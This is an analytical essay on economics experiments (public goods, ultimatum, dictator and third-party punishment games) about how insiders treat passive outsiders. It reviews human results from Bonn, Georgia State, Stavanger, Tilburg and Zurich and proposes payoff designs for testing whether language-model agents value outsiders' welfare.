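The passive players in Bonn were in the laboratory with the people who could hurt them. Delaney and Jacobson tested whether this kind of contact matters. In their public goods game, groups of four played eight rounds, and each member had 20 tokens per round. Each token a member kept was worth 2 cents to that member. Each token contributed paid 1 cent to each of the four group members and took 3 cents from each of two outsiders, so contributing a token rather than keeping it reduced the six people's combined earnings by 4 cents.

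In Delaney and Jacobson's experiment, groups contributed 47.3% of their tokens when there were no outsiders. Contributions fell to 24.9% when the outsiders were fellow participants in the room (p = 0.001). When the outsiders were in another room, contributions were 43.4%, not significantly lower than with no outsiders (p = 0.673). Delaney and Jacobson concluded that people show no restraint when they have little contact with those they harm.

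The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. Only ten groups played with outsiders in another room. If we treat the groups as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 8, so the experiment might have missed a moderate amount of restraint. The difference between the two kinds of outsider is significant in the full data (p = 0.014), but not if we count only each person's first game (p = 0.142).

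The two kinds of outsider differed in their roles as well as their location. The fellow participants were insiders in groups of their own, and nobody learned until the end whether they had been an outsider for someone else's group. Each player knew that another group might be taking money from them, which could have made it easier to imagine the outsiders' position. The people in the other room only filled in a survey, for a fixed payment minus whatever the insiders' contributions cost them. Delaney and Jacobson's comparison therefore can't separate the effect of contact from the effect of sharing the same risk.

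People contributed a quarter of their tokens even when fellow participants were at risk. They could have done so out of loyalty to the group, by mistake, or in the hope of encouraging others to contribute.

In a second set of games, the members took turns, one at a time, receiving 3 cents instead of 1 from every contributed token. The favoured member earned more by contributing a token than by keeping it, so a selfish player in that position would contribute everything. This means that when a favoured member holds back, selfishness can't be mistaken for concern about the outsiders.

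Favoured members contributed 93.1% of their tokens when there were no outsiders and 83.1% when contributing would harm fellow participants (p = 0.018). They contributed 84.9% when the outsiders were in the other room, but with so few groups this fall was not significant. The reduction for fellow participants is small, but it is some of the best evidence in the experiment that people will pay to spare outsiders. Keeping a token costs an insider 1 cent and saves the outsiders 6, so an insider who gives no weight to the rest of the group must value an outsider's cent at more than a sixth of their own to keep it. An insider who values the other members as much as themselves must value an outsider's cent at more than two-thirds of their own.

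The other three members did not hold back, contributing 35.7% of their tokens without outsiders, 36.3% when fellow participants would be harmed and 31.7% when the outsiders were elsewhere. Trading favours may have kept their contributions up. When fellow participants would be harmed, these members gave 41% of their tokens if the favoured member had been generous to them earlier, and 29% if not. Averaged over all versions, each token a player gave to a favoured member brought back about 0.91 tokens when it was that player's turn to be favoured. Giving the token cost a net 1 cent, and the 0.91 tokens were worth about 2.7 cents. Even a player with no loyalty to the group could therefore gain by contributing, at the outsiders' expense.

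### Falling behind the bystanders

People may also respond to how they compare with outsiders. Engel and Rockenbach (2009), in *We Are Not Alone*, studied a repeated public goods game with four insiders and three passive bystanders. Contributions harmed, helped or did not affect the bystanders, whose starting money also varied. Both harm and help reduced contributions whenever the insiders risked falling behind the bystanders. Even the presence of unaffected bystanders reduced contributions.

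Concern for bystanders would have raised contributions when contributing helped them, so it can't be the main reason contributions fell in both cases. Engel and Rockenbach suggested that people wanted the joint gains from cooperating but also compared their own earnings with everyone else's. Another version of the abstract of *We are not alone* adds that externalities had almost no effect unless groups had formed an explicit norm about how much to contribute.

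Researchers have since interpreted the result in two ways. Zhurakhovska describes insiders as trying to widen the gap between themselves and the bystanders, while Delaney and Jacobson attribute the behaviour to inequality aversion combined with conditional cooperation. Once insiders are safely ahead, people who want a wider gap would still like the bystanders to lose money, but people who dislike inequality would not.

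In the harmful version of this game, contributions still raised the combined payoff of insiders and bystanders. A player maximizing total welfare would therefore have contributed fully despite the harm, as would a player maximizing only the coalition's payoff. If contributions had held steady, that would not have shown that players were indifferent to the bystanders.

Fear of falling behind can't explain the Bonn results. In the first Bonn game, the passive player lost money whenever anyone cooperated, so even a cooperator who earned nothing finished ahead of the passive player. A dislike of being ahead doesn't explain the Georgia State results well either. Delaney and Jacobson point out that inequality aversion should have lowered contributions when the outsiders were in another room, but contributions barely changed in that case.

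### More cooperation at the public's expense

Most people who collude outside the laboratory deal with each other more than once. Åshild Johnsen and Ola Kvaløy studied repeated dealings in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, with 120 students at the University of Stavanger. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. When a match ended, the computer gave everyone a new partner, and each session lasted at least 31 matches.

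Each player earned 40 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 12 and the defector 50. For half of the students, each defection also sent 25 points' worth of money to the university's student organization. If the organization's money counts the same as the players', total welfare is 100 points when both players defect, 87 when one does and 80 when neither does.

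In the first round, 35% of students cooperated when doing so hurt the organization, compared with 55% in the ordinary game. The difference disappeared over the first ten matches and then reversed. Over all rounds, the cooperation rate was 48% when cooperating hurt the organization and 37% in the ordinary game, a difference significant only at the 10% level. After adjusting for the students' characteristics and the stage of the experiment, the gap was 14 percentage points, and it reached 21 points in the last 11 matches (both p < 0.01).

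A selfish player can also do better by cooperating here. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating throughout earns an expected 160 points, while defecting from the start earns 125. Concern for the organization should make cooperation less attractive, since defecting in every round would send it an expected 175 points. A player who valued those points at a quarter of their own would value defecting at about 169 points, more than the 160 from cooperating. Such concern may explain the low cooperation rate at the start, but it can't explain the later rise.

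Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the rise with a model by Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, in which people give more weight to a partner who treats them better than they expected. Players who know that cooperating costs the student organization money will expect less cooperation. When a partner cooperates anyway, they see it as a greater kindness and become more loyal, so the welfare weight a rises during the game. The longer runs of cooperation in the version with the organization are consistent with this.

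The explanation fits less well with how players treated new partners. In the first rounds of the last 11 matches, before the new partner had done anything kind, cooperation was 16 points higher in the version with the organization. By then, players had also seen a lot of cooperation, so it should have surprised them less. The experiment didn't measure players' expectations, so it can't show whether the explanation is right.

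The rise also may not be general. Each version had only three sessions of 20 students, who kept meeting one another. The statistical tests account for correlation among one student's choices, but not among the choices of different students in the same session. If cooperation spread by chance in one or two sessions, the tests would overstate the evidence. The setup was also unusual, because the outsider was an organization to which every student at the university belonged, and cooperating withheld a donation instead of taking money from someone.

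### Why the results disagree

People may have restrained themselves most where the harm was largest compared with the insiders' gain. To check this, we can treat each choice as if it were a single round. The last column of the table gives the weight b above which an insider who values the other insiders fully (a = 1) stops cooperating.

| Choice | Cost to the player | Gain to other insiders | Loss to outsiders | Weight b needed to stop |
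|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, largest harm, partner defects | €2.45 | €7.55 | €4.80 | 1.06 |
| Stavanger, partner cooperates | 10 points | 28 points | 25 points | 0.72 |
| Stavanger, partner defects | 13 points | 25 points | 25 points | 0.48 |
| Georgia State, one token, equal returns | 1 cent | 3 cents | 6 cents | 0.33 |

Players in Bonn reduced their cooperation the most, even though they needed the most concern for the outsider to justify stopping. At Georgia State, a weight of a third on the outsiders' payoffs was enough to justify stopping, yet contributions hardly changed when the outsiders were in another room.

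Players' power to prevent harm doesn't explain the disagreement either. At Georgia State and Stavanger, every choice not to cooperate saved the outsiders something, whatever the other insiders did. In the first Bonn game, a player who defected might save the outsider nothing. If that power were the main influence, the Bonn players should have shown the least restraint.

Contact with the outsiders explains the results better. Harm reduced cooperation in the two cases where the outsiders were participants in the same laboratory, but did not reduce it significantly at Georgia State when the outsiders were elsewhere. The main exception is the start of the Stavanger experiment, where cooperation was 20 points lower although no individual outsider was present. People can evidently cooperate less for the sake of an organization they know, at least for a while.

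Repetition may explain why that restraint didn't last, although a few rounds are not enough. In the equal-return games at Georgia State, contributions in the first round were 4 percentage points lower with outsiders than without them, averaged over both kinds of outsider. By the last round, they were 10 points lower. But people there played only 16 rounds and knew when the game would end, while the students in Stavanger played more than a hundred and never knew which round of a match would be the last. The Stavanger students had more time to learn that cooperation was profitable and to see others ignore the harm.

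Contact and long experience are therefore the best-supported explanations, but no experiment has varied them together. A researcher could run the Bonn game over 30 matches, with the passive player in the laboratory for half the pairs and in another building for the rest. Until someone does this, the one-shot results are the better guide to whether people care about an outsider.

### Why the same test can fail with language models

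No published experiment appears to have put LLM agents in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game with a passive outsider whose real-money payoff depends on the result. Copying the Bonn design might not fill this gap. Half of the players in Bonn cooperated when there was no outsider, so their cooperation rate had room to fall when cooperation hurt one. The models in *CoopEval* always defected in the plain one-shot dilemmas, so adding harm to an outsider could not have lowered their cooperation rate, however much they cared about the outsider.

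Statisticians call this a floor effect, and it can ruin an experiment well before the baseline reaches zero. Suppose that half of all cooperators would stop if an outsider were at risk. With a baseline of 50%, cooperation falls to 25%, and an experimenter needs about 60 independent choices in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level. With a baseline of 4%, cooperation falls to 2%, and the experimenter needs about 1,160. Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, so experimenters can manage a low baseline. More games don't help when the baseline is zero, because cooperation can't fall any further.

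*CoopEval* also prompted the models to be selfish. A model that follows this instruction will ignore the outsider, even if it wouldn't do so without the instruction. A test of concern for outsiders should therefore explain the payoffs without telling the model what to aim for.

If a model still always defects, the experimenter can make its cooperation help the outsider, so that concern for the outsider would raise cooperation above zero. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If it also gives the outsider x, an agent that puts weight a on the partner's payoff and b on the outsider's cooperates when 2a + bx > 1. A model that defects without an outsider but cooperates when x is 10 must put positive weight on the outsider's payoff, provided it understands both games and expects its partner to act the same way in each.

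A test for harm should start from a game in which the model has a reason to cooperate. Repeating the game gives it one, but the Stavanger results show that loyalty, learning and self-interest can then hide any concern for the outsider. A contract makes for a clearer test. If a defector must give the other player 2 points, as in the earlier example, cooperating earns the model 1 point more than defecting and leaves its partner's payoff unchanged. If each cooperative move also takes h points from an outsider, the model has to choose between gaining 1 point for itself and sparing the outsider a loss of h points.

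Selfish agents and coalition maximizers both cooperate in this game. An agent defects if bh, the weight it gives the outsider's payoff times the harm to the outsider, exceeds 1. A total-welfare maximizer therefore defects whenever the harm is above 1 point. Loyalty to the partner can't affect the choice, because the partner's payoff doesn't depend on the model's move. The experimenter can raise h step by step and record where the model stops cooperating. If it stops between h = 4 and h = 5, b is between 0.2 and 0.25, assuming the model weighs payoffs and isn't following a rule against harm.

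## How do bargainers treat a third person who has no say?

In the dilemmas so far, outsiders gained or lost as a side effect of the insiders' cooperation. In some bargaining experiments, the insiders decide directly how much of a sum of money goes to someone who can't object.

Most of these experiments build on the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide some money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this will offer almost nothing. In practice, proposers often offer half. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) cites a $10 experiment in which American responders rejected offers of 30% or less at least half the time.

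A generous offer can therefore come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes the fear by taking away the responder's veto. In another experiment that Kagel and Wolfe cite, more than half of the dictators still gave something when dividing $5 or $10. On average, though, dictators give less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game.

### A dummy player without a veto

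*Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1998) combined the ultimatum and dictator games. The experiment put 216 students at Tilburg University in groups of three. The proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among all three members and had to give each at least 5 points. The responder could accept or reject the division, and if the responder rejected it, all three got nothing. The third member, called the dummy player, made no decisions.

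Before deciding, the responder saw the whole offer, only their own share, or only the dummy's share, depending on the condition. The proposer always knew what the responder would see. In some sessions, players rotated through all three conditions over nine rounds, with new partners each time. The rejections in the table come from those sessions.

| What the responder saw | Responder's average share | Dummy's average share | Offers rejected |
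|---|---|---|---|
| The whole offer | About 40 points | About 10 points | 1 of 108 |
| Only their own share | About 40 points | Close to the minimum of 5 in the last rounds | 3 of 108 |
| Only the dummy's share | About 12 points at first, then less | More than the responder's | 18 of 108 |

Proposers cut the share of the dummy, the player with no say, to almost nothing and kept the difference when responders couldn't see that share. When responders couldn't see their own share, proposers cut that instead, leaving responders with less than the dummy even though they could veto the offer. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers had no intrinsic interest in fairness and were trying to avoid rejection.

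Responders who saw only the dummy's share rejected 17% of offers, but probably not for the dummy's sake, since they rejected both low and high shares. Güth and van Damme suggest that they used the dummy's share as a clue to their own, taking a low share as a sign of a greedy proposer and a high share as a sign of one only pretending to be generous. These responders also didn't know how much they were giving up by rejecting. When players stayed in one condition throughout a session, they rejected around 8% of offers in each of the three conditions.

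The researchers could not attribute any rejection to the dummy's low share alone. But a rejection also took away whatever the dummy was going to get, so a responder who cared only about the dummy's earnings would have accepted every offer. The result therefore doesn't show that responders didn't care about the dummy.

### Paying the dummy after a rejection

Kagel and Wolfe removed this problem by giving the dummy a separate payment when the responder rejected. Their proposers divided $15 among themselves and two other people, without knowing which of the two would have the veto. A random draw then decided whose answer counted. After a rejection, the proposer and the responder got nothing, and the dummy got $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. In another session, the dummy lost $10 from a starting balance of $15.

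| Dummy's payment after a rejection | Offers rejected |
|---|---|
| −$10 | 14% |
| $0 | 21% |
| $1 | 15% |
| $3 | 18% |
| $12 | 22% |

Suppose the proposer keeps $9 and offers $3 to each of the others. If the dummy gets $12 after a rejection, rejecting costs the responder $3 and gives the dummy $9 more. A responder with no concern for the proposer should then reject if they value a dollar for the dummy at more than a third of a dollar for themselves. If the dummy gets $0 after a rejection, the same responder should accept. Concern for the dummy should therefore make rejections more common in the $12 session, but they were less common. Responders rejected 15 of 53 offers of about $3 in that session and 7 of 15 in the $0 session.

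Inequality aversion doesn't explain the results either. A responder who rejects the $9, $3 and $3 split ends up $12 behind the dummy, while one who accepts ends up only $6 behind the proposer, so anyone who dislikes being behind should accept. Yet in the $12 session, responders rejected 20% of the offers where accepting would have left them less far behind than rejecting.

After Kagel and Wolfe controlled for differences in the offers, positive payments to the dummy reduced rejections only slightly, if at all, and the $12 payment had the smallest effect. The $10 loss made no significant difference, although that session had only 14 responders. Most responders seem to have wanted to punish a stingy proposer, regardless of what happened to the dummy.

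The proposers' behaviour supports the idea that fear of a veto drives generosity. The median offer was $7 for the proposer and $4 for each of the other two people, and 71% of offers gave those two equal amounts. The person who turned out to be the dummy was typically offered about 27% of the money, compared with about 8% in Tilburg when the responder saw the whole offer. Proposers in the later experiment had a selfish reason to treat both people well, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

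Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, ran a similar test with 30 groups of three. The proposer offered the responder a split of $10. The third party got $0, $5 or $10, depending on the game, if the responder rejected the offer, and nothing otherwise. Rejections were no more common when the third party would get $10 than when they would get nothing (p = 0.76), but they were more common at $5. Concern for the third party can't easily explain this, because a rejection would have helped them more at $10.

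In a second set of games, the proposer divided the $10 between the responder and the third party, and received $0, $5 or $10 if the responder rejected the offer. Responders rejected less often in these games, presumably because they didn't want to reward a proposer who had made them a low offer. But they rejected more often when the proposer got $0 either way than when the proposer stood to gain $5 or $10. Rejecting in the $0 game hurt only the responder and the third party, so Bereby-Meyer and Niederle point out that these rejections can't be explained by a wish to punish the proposer, or by responders comparing their payoff only with the proposer's. Some responders may have resented a passive third party getting more than they did.

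### Responders who notice the third person

Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, asked responders in advance how they would answer each possible offer. About half considered only their own share. The rest also considered a second responder's share, but some rejected offers that gave that person too little and others rejected offers that gave them too much. If responders are similarly divided over a dummy's share, changing the dummy's payment might barely affect the overall rejection rate. But the second responder in this experiment also had a veto, so people may not treat a powerless player the same way.

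In *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, Pfister and Böhm (2012) let responders accept an offer, cancel the proposer's share or cancel the third party's share. Responders who cancelled either share also lost their own. In the first study, 127 students considered imaginary divisions of €100. When the responder's share was €20, 59.8% accepted if the third party got €1, and 85% if the third party also got €20. In the second study, which paid real money, all 39 students who rejected an offer cancelled the proposer's share. Students reported envy when the third party got more than they did, but envy didn't predict rejections.

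The rise from 59.8% to 85% might reflect concern for the third party or a reaction to the proposer's greed, because the proposer kept €79 in the first case and €60 in the second. The second study doesn't separate these explanations either. Students were more likely to accept €5 when the third party also got €5 than when the third party got €1, but the proposer's share was €10 in the first case and €14 in the second. When the total and the responder's share are fixed, every euro added to the third party's share comes from the proposer.

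*Do we care about the powerless third?* (Alexopoulos, Pfabigan, Lamm and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 16 responders saw a long series of offers. They accepted equal three-way splits significantly more often than offers that were unfair only to the dummy, the player with no say. In those unfair offers, the dummy got less than 15% and the proposer usually kept about half the money or more. The experiment paid out only four of the 162 rounds, chosen at random, so rejecting a €4 share cost a responder only about 10 cents on average.

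The dummy in that experiment was fictitious, but the same pattern appeared in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, where the dummy was a real person in the same room. A computer made half of the offers, and responders accepted 53% of these and 52% of the offers from people. Responders had no greedy person to punish when a computer made the offer, so at least some of them probably disliked the unequal split itself.

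### What a fixed sum can't show

These results don't show whether the players would maximize total welfare. In the Tilburg game, every accepted offer is worth 120 points in total and every rejected offer is worth nothing. A responder who maximizes total welfare therefore accepts every offer, including one that gives the dummy 5 points. A proposer who maximizes total welfare is indifferent between 40 points each and a split of 75, 40 and 5, provided the responder will accept both. Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2007), in *Interregional diversity of fairness concerns*, also point out that in ultimatum games in general, only a rejection changes the total.

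Low shares for the dummy are weak evidence of indifference. Points move from the proposer to the dummy one-for-one, so a proposer with a fixed welfare weight on the dummy will give up a point only if that weight is above 1. A proposer who values the dummy's points at 90% of their own will give the minimum, just as a selfish one will.

A high share for the dummy is ambiguous too. If the responder can see that share, a selfish proposer might raise it to avoid a veto. A proposer who gives the dummy a third of the money even when the responder can't see it probably cares about fair shares, which is different from wanting the largest total.

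### Tripling the dummy's share

A small change to the payoffs makes total welfare depend on the proposer's split. Suppose the responder always gets 40 of the 120 points and has no veto. The proposer divides the other 80 with the dummy, keeping at least 5 and giving at least 5, and the experimenter triples whatever the dummy gets. Each point given away lowers the proposer's payoff by 1 and raises total welfare by 2.

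| Proposer | Points given to the dummy | Final payoffs (proposer, responder, dummy) | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 5 | 75, 40, 15 | 130 |
| Coalition maximizer | 5 | 75, 40, 15 | 130 |
| Inequality-averse agent (β = 0.7) | 20 | 60, 40, 60 | 160 |
| Agent that always splits the original sum equally | 40 | 40, 40, 120 | 200 |
| Total-welfare maximizer | 75 | 5, 40, 225 | 270 |

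Under the formula given earlier, the inequality-averse agent stops at 20 because any further gift would put the dummy ahead. Without the tripling, it would give 40, the same as the agent that splits everything equally. The tripled version also detects milder concern for the dummy, since a proposer who puts a fixed weight on the dummy's payoff gives more than the minimum whenever that weight exceeds 1/3. With a multiplier of ten, any weight above 0.1 is enough.

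The selfish agent and the coalition maximizer still make the same choice, because the responder's share is fixed. A second round can tell them apart if it fixes the dummy's share and doubles whatever the proposer gives the responder. The coalition maximizer then gives as much as it can, and the selfish agent gives the minimum.

Leaving out the veto is important because a selfish proposer might give the dummy more to please a responder who could reject the offer, as proposers seem to have done in Tilburg.

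Experimenters can test responders in a similar way by raising the third party's payment after a rejection in Bereby-Meyer and Niederle's game. In the $10 version, the total payout is $10 whether the responder accepts or rejects, so a total-welfare maximizer is indifferent. If the third party got $20 instead, a total-welfare maximizer would reject even an equal split of $5 each, while a selfish agent and a coalition maximizer would accept it. An equal split also gives the responder little reason to be angry with the proposer, so a rejection is unlikely to be punishment.

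No one appears to have published results for LLM agents in three-person ultimatum or dictator games with a dummy player. A test should include both the original payoffs and the tripled ones. Language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of the ultimatum game, and a model might propose equal shares because they are called fair in those descriptions. If it gives the dummy 40 points in both versions, it is probably following a rule about equal shares. If it gives 75 points when the experimenter triples them but fewer when the experimenter doesn't, it is responding to how much the dummy gains.

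## What does punishing on behalf of someone else reveal?

A responder who rejects a low offer might be acting out of anger at their own treatment. Third-party punishment games remove that motive by giving the choice to punish to an observer who has lost nothing. After one player treats another badly, the observer can pay to reduce the first player's payoff.

Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran the best-known versions with students in Zurich and published them in 2004. In the first, player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 to player B, who had none. The observer had 50 points and could spend them on "deduction points", each taking 3 points from A. Everyone played once, anonymously, and the instructions avoided the word "punish". The 22 observers decided in advance how to respond to each possible gift.

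Roughly 60% of observers punished A at each gift level below half. When A gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which reduced A's total by 42. A lost about 8.4 points for every 10 held back, so A still gained slightly by being selfish.

In the second game, A and B played a prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep 10 points or hand them over, and the experimenters tripled whatever a player handed over. The 24 observers had 40 points each.

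| Player's move | Partner's move | Observers who punished the player | Average points spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | Cooperated | 45.8% | 3.35 |
| Defected | Defected | 20.8% | 0.58 |
| Cooperated | Defected | 8.3% | 0.06 |
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 4.2% | 0.08 |

People punished harder when they were involved themselves. In a further experiment, players spent an average of 8.4 points punishing a partner who defected, but only 3.1 points punishing someone in another group who defected on a cooperating partner.

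### Why concern for the victim isn't enough

The victim gets nothing from the punishment in these games. Each deduction point takes 1 point from the observer and 3 from the punished player, so it lowers total welfare by 4. Neither a total-welfare maximizer nor a selfish agent would therefore ever punish.

If the observer puts weight w on the punished player's payoff, spending a point on punishment changes the observer's utility by −1 − 3w. An observer with fixed weights therefore punishes only if w is below −1/3. The victim's payoff stays the same, so the weight on it doesn't affect the decision. Punishment reveals hostility towards the person punished, but it isn't direct evidence of how much the observer values the victim's payoff.

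The hostility depends on what the person did, so general spite can't explain it. Observers rarely punished cooperators or spent much to punish people who gave half. Inequality aversion explains more of the results. When A gives nothing, A has 100 points and the observer has 50, and each point the observer spends on punishment narrows that gap by 2. The inequality-averse agent from earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.7, would spend 25 points to close it. But that agent would not punish two players who both defected, because they had 25 points each and the observer had 40. A fifth of the observers did punish in that case, which fits better with enforcing a norm of cooperation.

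Someone who cares about total welfare might still punish to deter bad behaviour, but in a one-shot game the observer chooses too late to change what A did, and the two never meet again. People might give more if they generally expect punishment, but the average gift in the first game was 24.5 points, not far above the roughly 20% typical without punishment.

Observers may also punish to look good. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes a human study in which people trusted punishers with more money, and the punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When the researchers simulated the game with artificial agents, punishment rates dropped by 16% if the decision was private. The Zurich experiment was anonymous, so reputation is a weaker explanation there.

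### Language models as observers

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave a similar game to 1,017 people and four language models. In each of 60 trials, one player divided 30 points with another, and the split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer had 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's payoff to zero. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

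The last column below comes from a statistical model that predicts each choice. A negative number means that higher costs made punishment less likely.

| Observer | Trials in which it punished | Influence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 68% | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | +0.14 |

People punished more as the split became more unequal, and each extra 2.9 points of cost more than halved their odds of punishing. The models' punishment rates jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about level. Cost deterred all four models less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

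Ten of the 60 trials had an equal split. An observer that punished every unequal split, whatever the price, and never an equal one would punish in 83% of trials. DeepSeek-V3's rate was very close to that. GPT-3.5's was higher, so it must have punished some equal splits.

Inequality aversion can't explain such a rule. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves the two players with 0 and 14, and no values of α and β in the formula given earlier would justify giving up 6 points or more to do that.

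The prompt's wording may be a simpler explanation. The researchers told the models that giving 15 might be fair and that other allocations were "not absolutely fair", so a model could follow this hint without weighing anything. But people who read similar instructions still responded gradually. Asking for emotion ratings during each trial was also enough to increase punishment, even though the payoffs hadn't changed. This increase was larger in three of the models than in people.

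*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same kind of 60-trial task to five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished most and largely ignored the cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average, and more often when the split was very unequal. LLaMA-3-8B punished often but responded less to the split and the cost, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished and responded to neither. GPT-3.5 was far more punitive than people in *Outraged AI* but close to them here, which suggests that its punishment rate depends heavily on the set-up.

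Newer models punish less. The 2026 version of *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models in a 60-round game of the same kind. The human punishment rate was again 35%.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 49% | Gemini 3 Pro: 13% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 36% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 20% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 44% | GPT-5: 33% |
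| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 79% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 71% |

The other two were versions of Qwen3, which punished 58% of the time with explicit reasoning and 83% without it. Lei and colleagues conclude that moderately capable models punish rigidly, while the most capable ones show restraint closer to people's. They base this on a curve fitted to only ten models.

I would hesitate to call the restraint prosocial, because an observer that never punishes could be selfish or could be maximizing total welfare. Lei and colleagues found that a model of pure self-interest predicted 88% of Gemini 3 Pro's choices, but a model of total-welfare maximization would have done about as well, since both predict acceptance whenever punishing costs anything.

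### Punishing without cooperating

One way to interpret a model's refusal to punish is to look at how the same model plays other games. Li and Shirado (2025) did this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using pairs of models from the same developer, one with explicit reasoning and one without.

In the third-party game, everyone starts with 100 points. One player takes from another, gaining 30 points while the victim loses 50. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. Punishing destroys 36 points and gives nothing back to the victim.

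| Model | Explicit reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Punished the taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95% | 98% |
| o1 | Yes | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0% | 100% |

Each rate comes from 100 trials. Explicit reasoning reduced punishment in the OpenAI and Google models, but increased it in DeepSeek's models and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and Shirado did not vary the cost or the unfairness, so these rates can't show how sensitive the models are to either. They also did not run the game with people, so the rates can't show how the models compare with humans.

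o1's lower punishment rate has been described as a withdrawal from prosocial effort. Its low cooperation rate makes self-interest a better explanation than concern for total welfare, because an agent maximizing total welfare would have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where giving up 100 points would have given its partner 200. Yet it always gave up 6 points to punish the taker, even though this raised nobody's payoff. A researcher who had seen only the punishment game might have concluded that R1 was committed to defending other people's interests.

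Imitation may explain some of this. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that human-like punishment by language models is unsurprising, since they learn from human data. Models may also treat fairness differently when they divide resources themselves. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah found in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that several leading models tended to favour collective welfare over equal shares when told to be fair. Punishing a 16:14 split, by contrast, sacrifices collective welfare.

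The observer's choice would be more informative if the observer could also spend 1 point to give the victim 3. A total-welfare maximizer would do that, a selfish agent would keep its points, and an agent concerned only with enforcing the norm would still punish.

### Punishing people who cooperate against an outsider

An observer who punishes defectors would help a cartel keep prices high. In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected against a cooperator earned an extra 10 points but lost an average of 10.05 points to the observer's punishment. If the two players had been running a cartel, one such observer would, on average, have cancelled the gain from breaking it.

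Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson make the general point in the title of their paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups", which *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) cites.

A more informative game would let the observer punish either side of a harmful deal. Take the cartel from the first section and multiply its payoffs by ten:

| Insiders who keep the price high | Insiders' payoffs | Public's payoff | Total |
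|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20, 20 | 60 | 100 |
| One | 0, 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Neither | 10, 10 | 100 | 120 |

The observer has 50 points, and each point it spends takes 3 from an insider of its choice. Each insider gets an extra 10 points at the start to cover any fines. Nobody can bribe the observer, so the game doesn't model bribed officials who punish the wrong people.

In a single round, none of the three basic types punishes anyone, not even the coalition maximizer, which here is an observer that counts its own payoff and the insiders' but ignores the public's. Only an agent that enforces a norm has a reason to punish, and its choice of target shows which norm it enforces. An agent that enforces loyalty fines the member who broke the deal, while one that enforces a rule against harming outsiders fines whoever kept the price high.

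Inequality aversion gives the observer no reason to fine either insider, because the observer has more points than both of them. A wish to take from the richest player doesn't explain fining the cooperators either, since the public has the most points in every outcome.

The fines can separate the three basic types only if they change what happens next. Suppose the insiders are simple programs that repeat their last move every round unless the observer fines them, which makes them switch to the other move. The observer knows this and that more rounds will follow. If both insiders are keeping the price high, fining each of them once destroys 8 points but raises total welfare by 20 in every later round. If one has broken the deal, fining that insider destroys 4 points and raises the insiders' combined payoff by 10 in every later round, at the public's expense.

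| Observer | Whom it fines in a single round | Whom it fines when fines change later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | Nobody | Nobody |
| Coalition maximizer | Nobody | Members who break the deal |
| Total-welfare maximizer | Nobody | Members who keep the price high |
| Enforcer of loyalty | Members who break the deal | Members who break the deal |
| Enforcer of a rule against harm | Members who keep the price high | Members who keep the price high |

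Together, the two versions separate all five types. As a control, the same observer should judge a deal that doesn't affect the public. If more rounds remain, a total-welfare maximizer would fine the member who broke this deal, because future cooperation would raise total welfare. An agent that simply dislikes cooperators would still fine those who cooperate.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment, with people or with language models. Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma had two players who could cooperate but no outsider for them to harm. Li and Shirado's game had a passive victim, but the taker acted alone, so there was no deal to keep or break.

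Language models would be convenient subjects because many punish readily, which would reduce the floor effect that spoils one-shot cooperation tests. As in the Bonn experiment, the instructions should not mention markets or cartels.

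## What do bribery games show about deals that harm the public?

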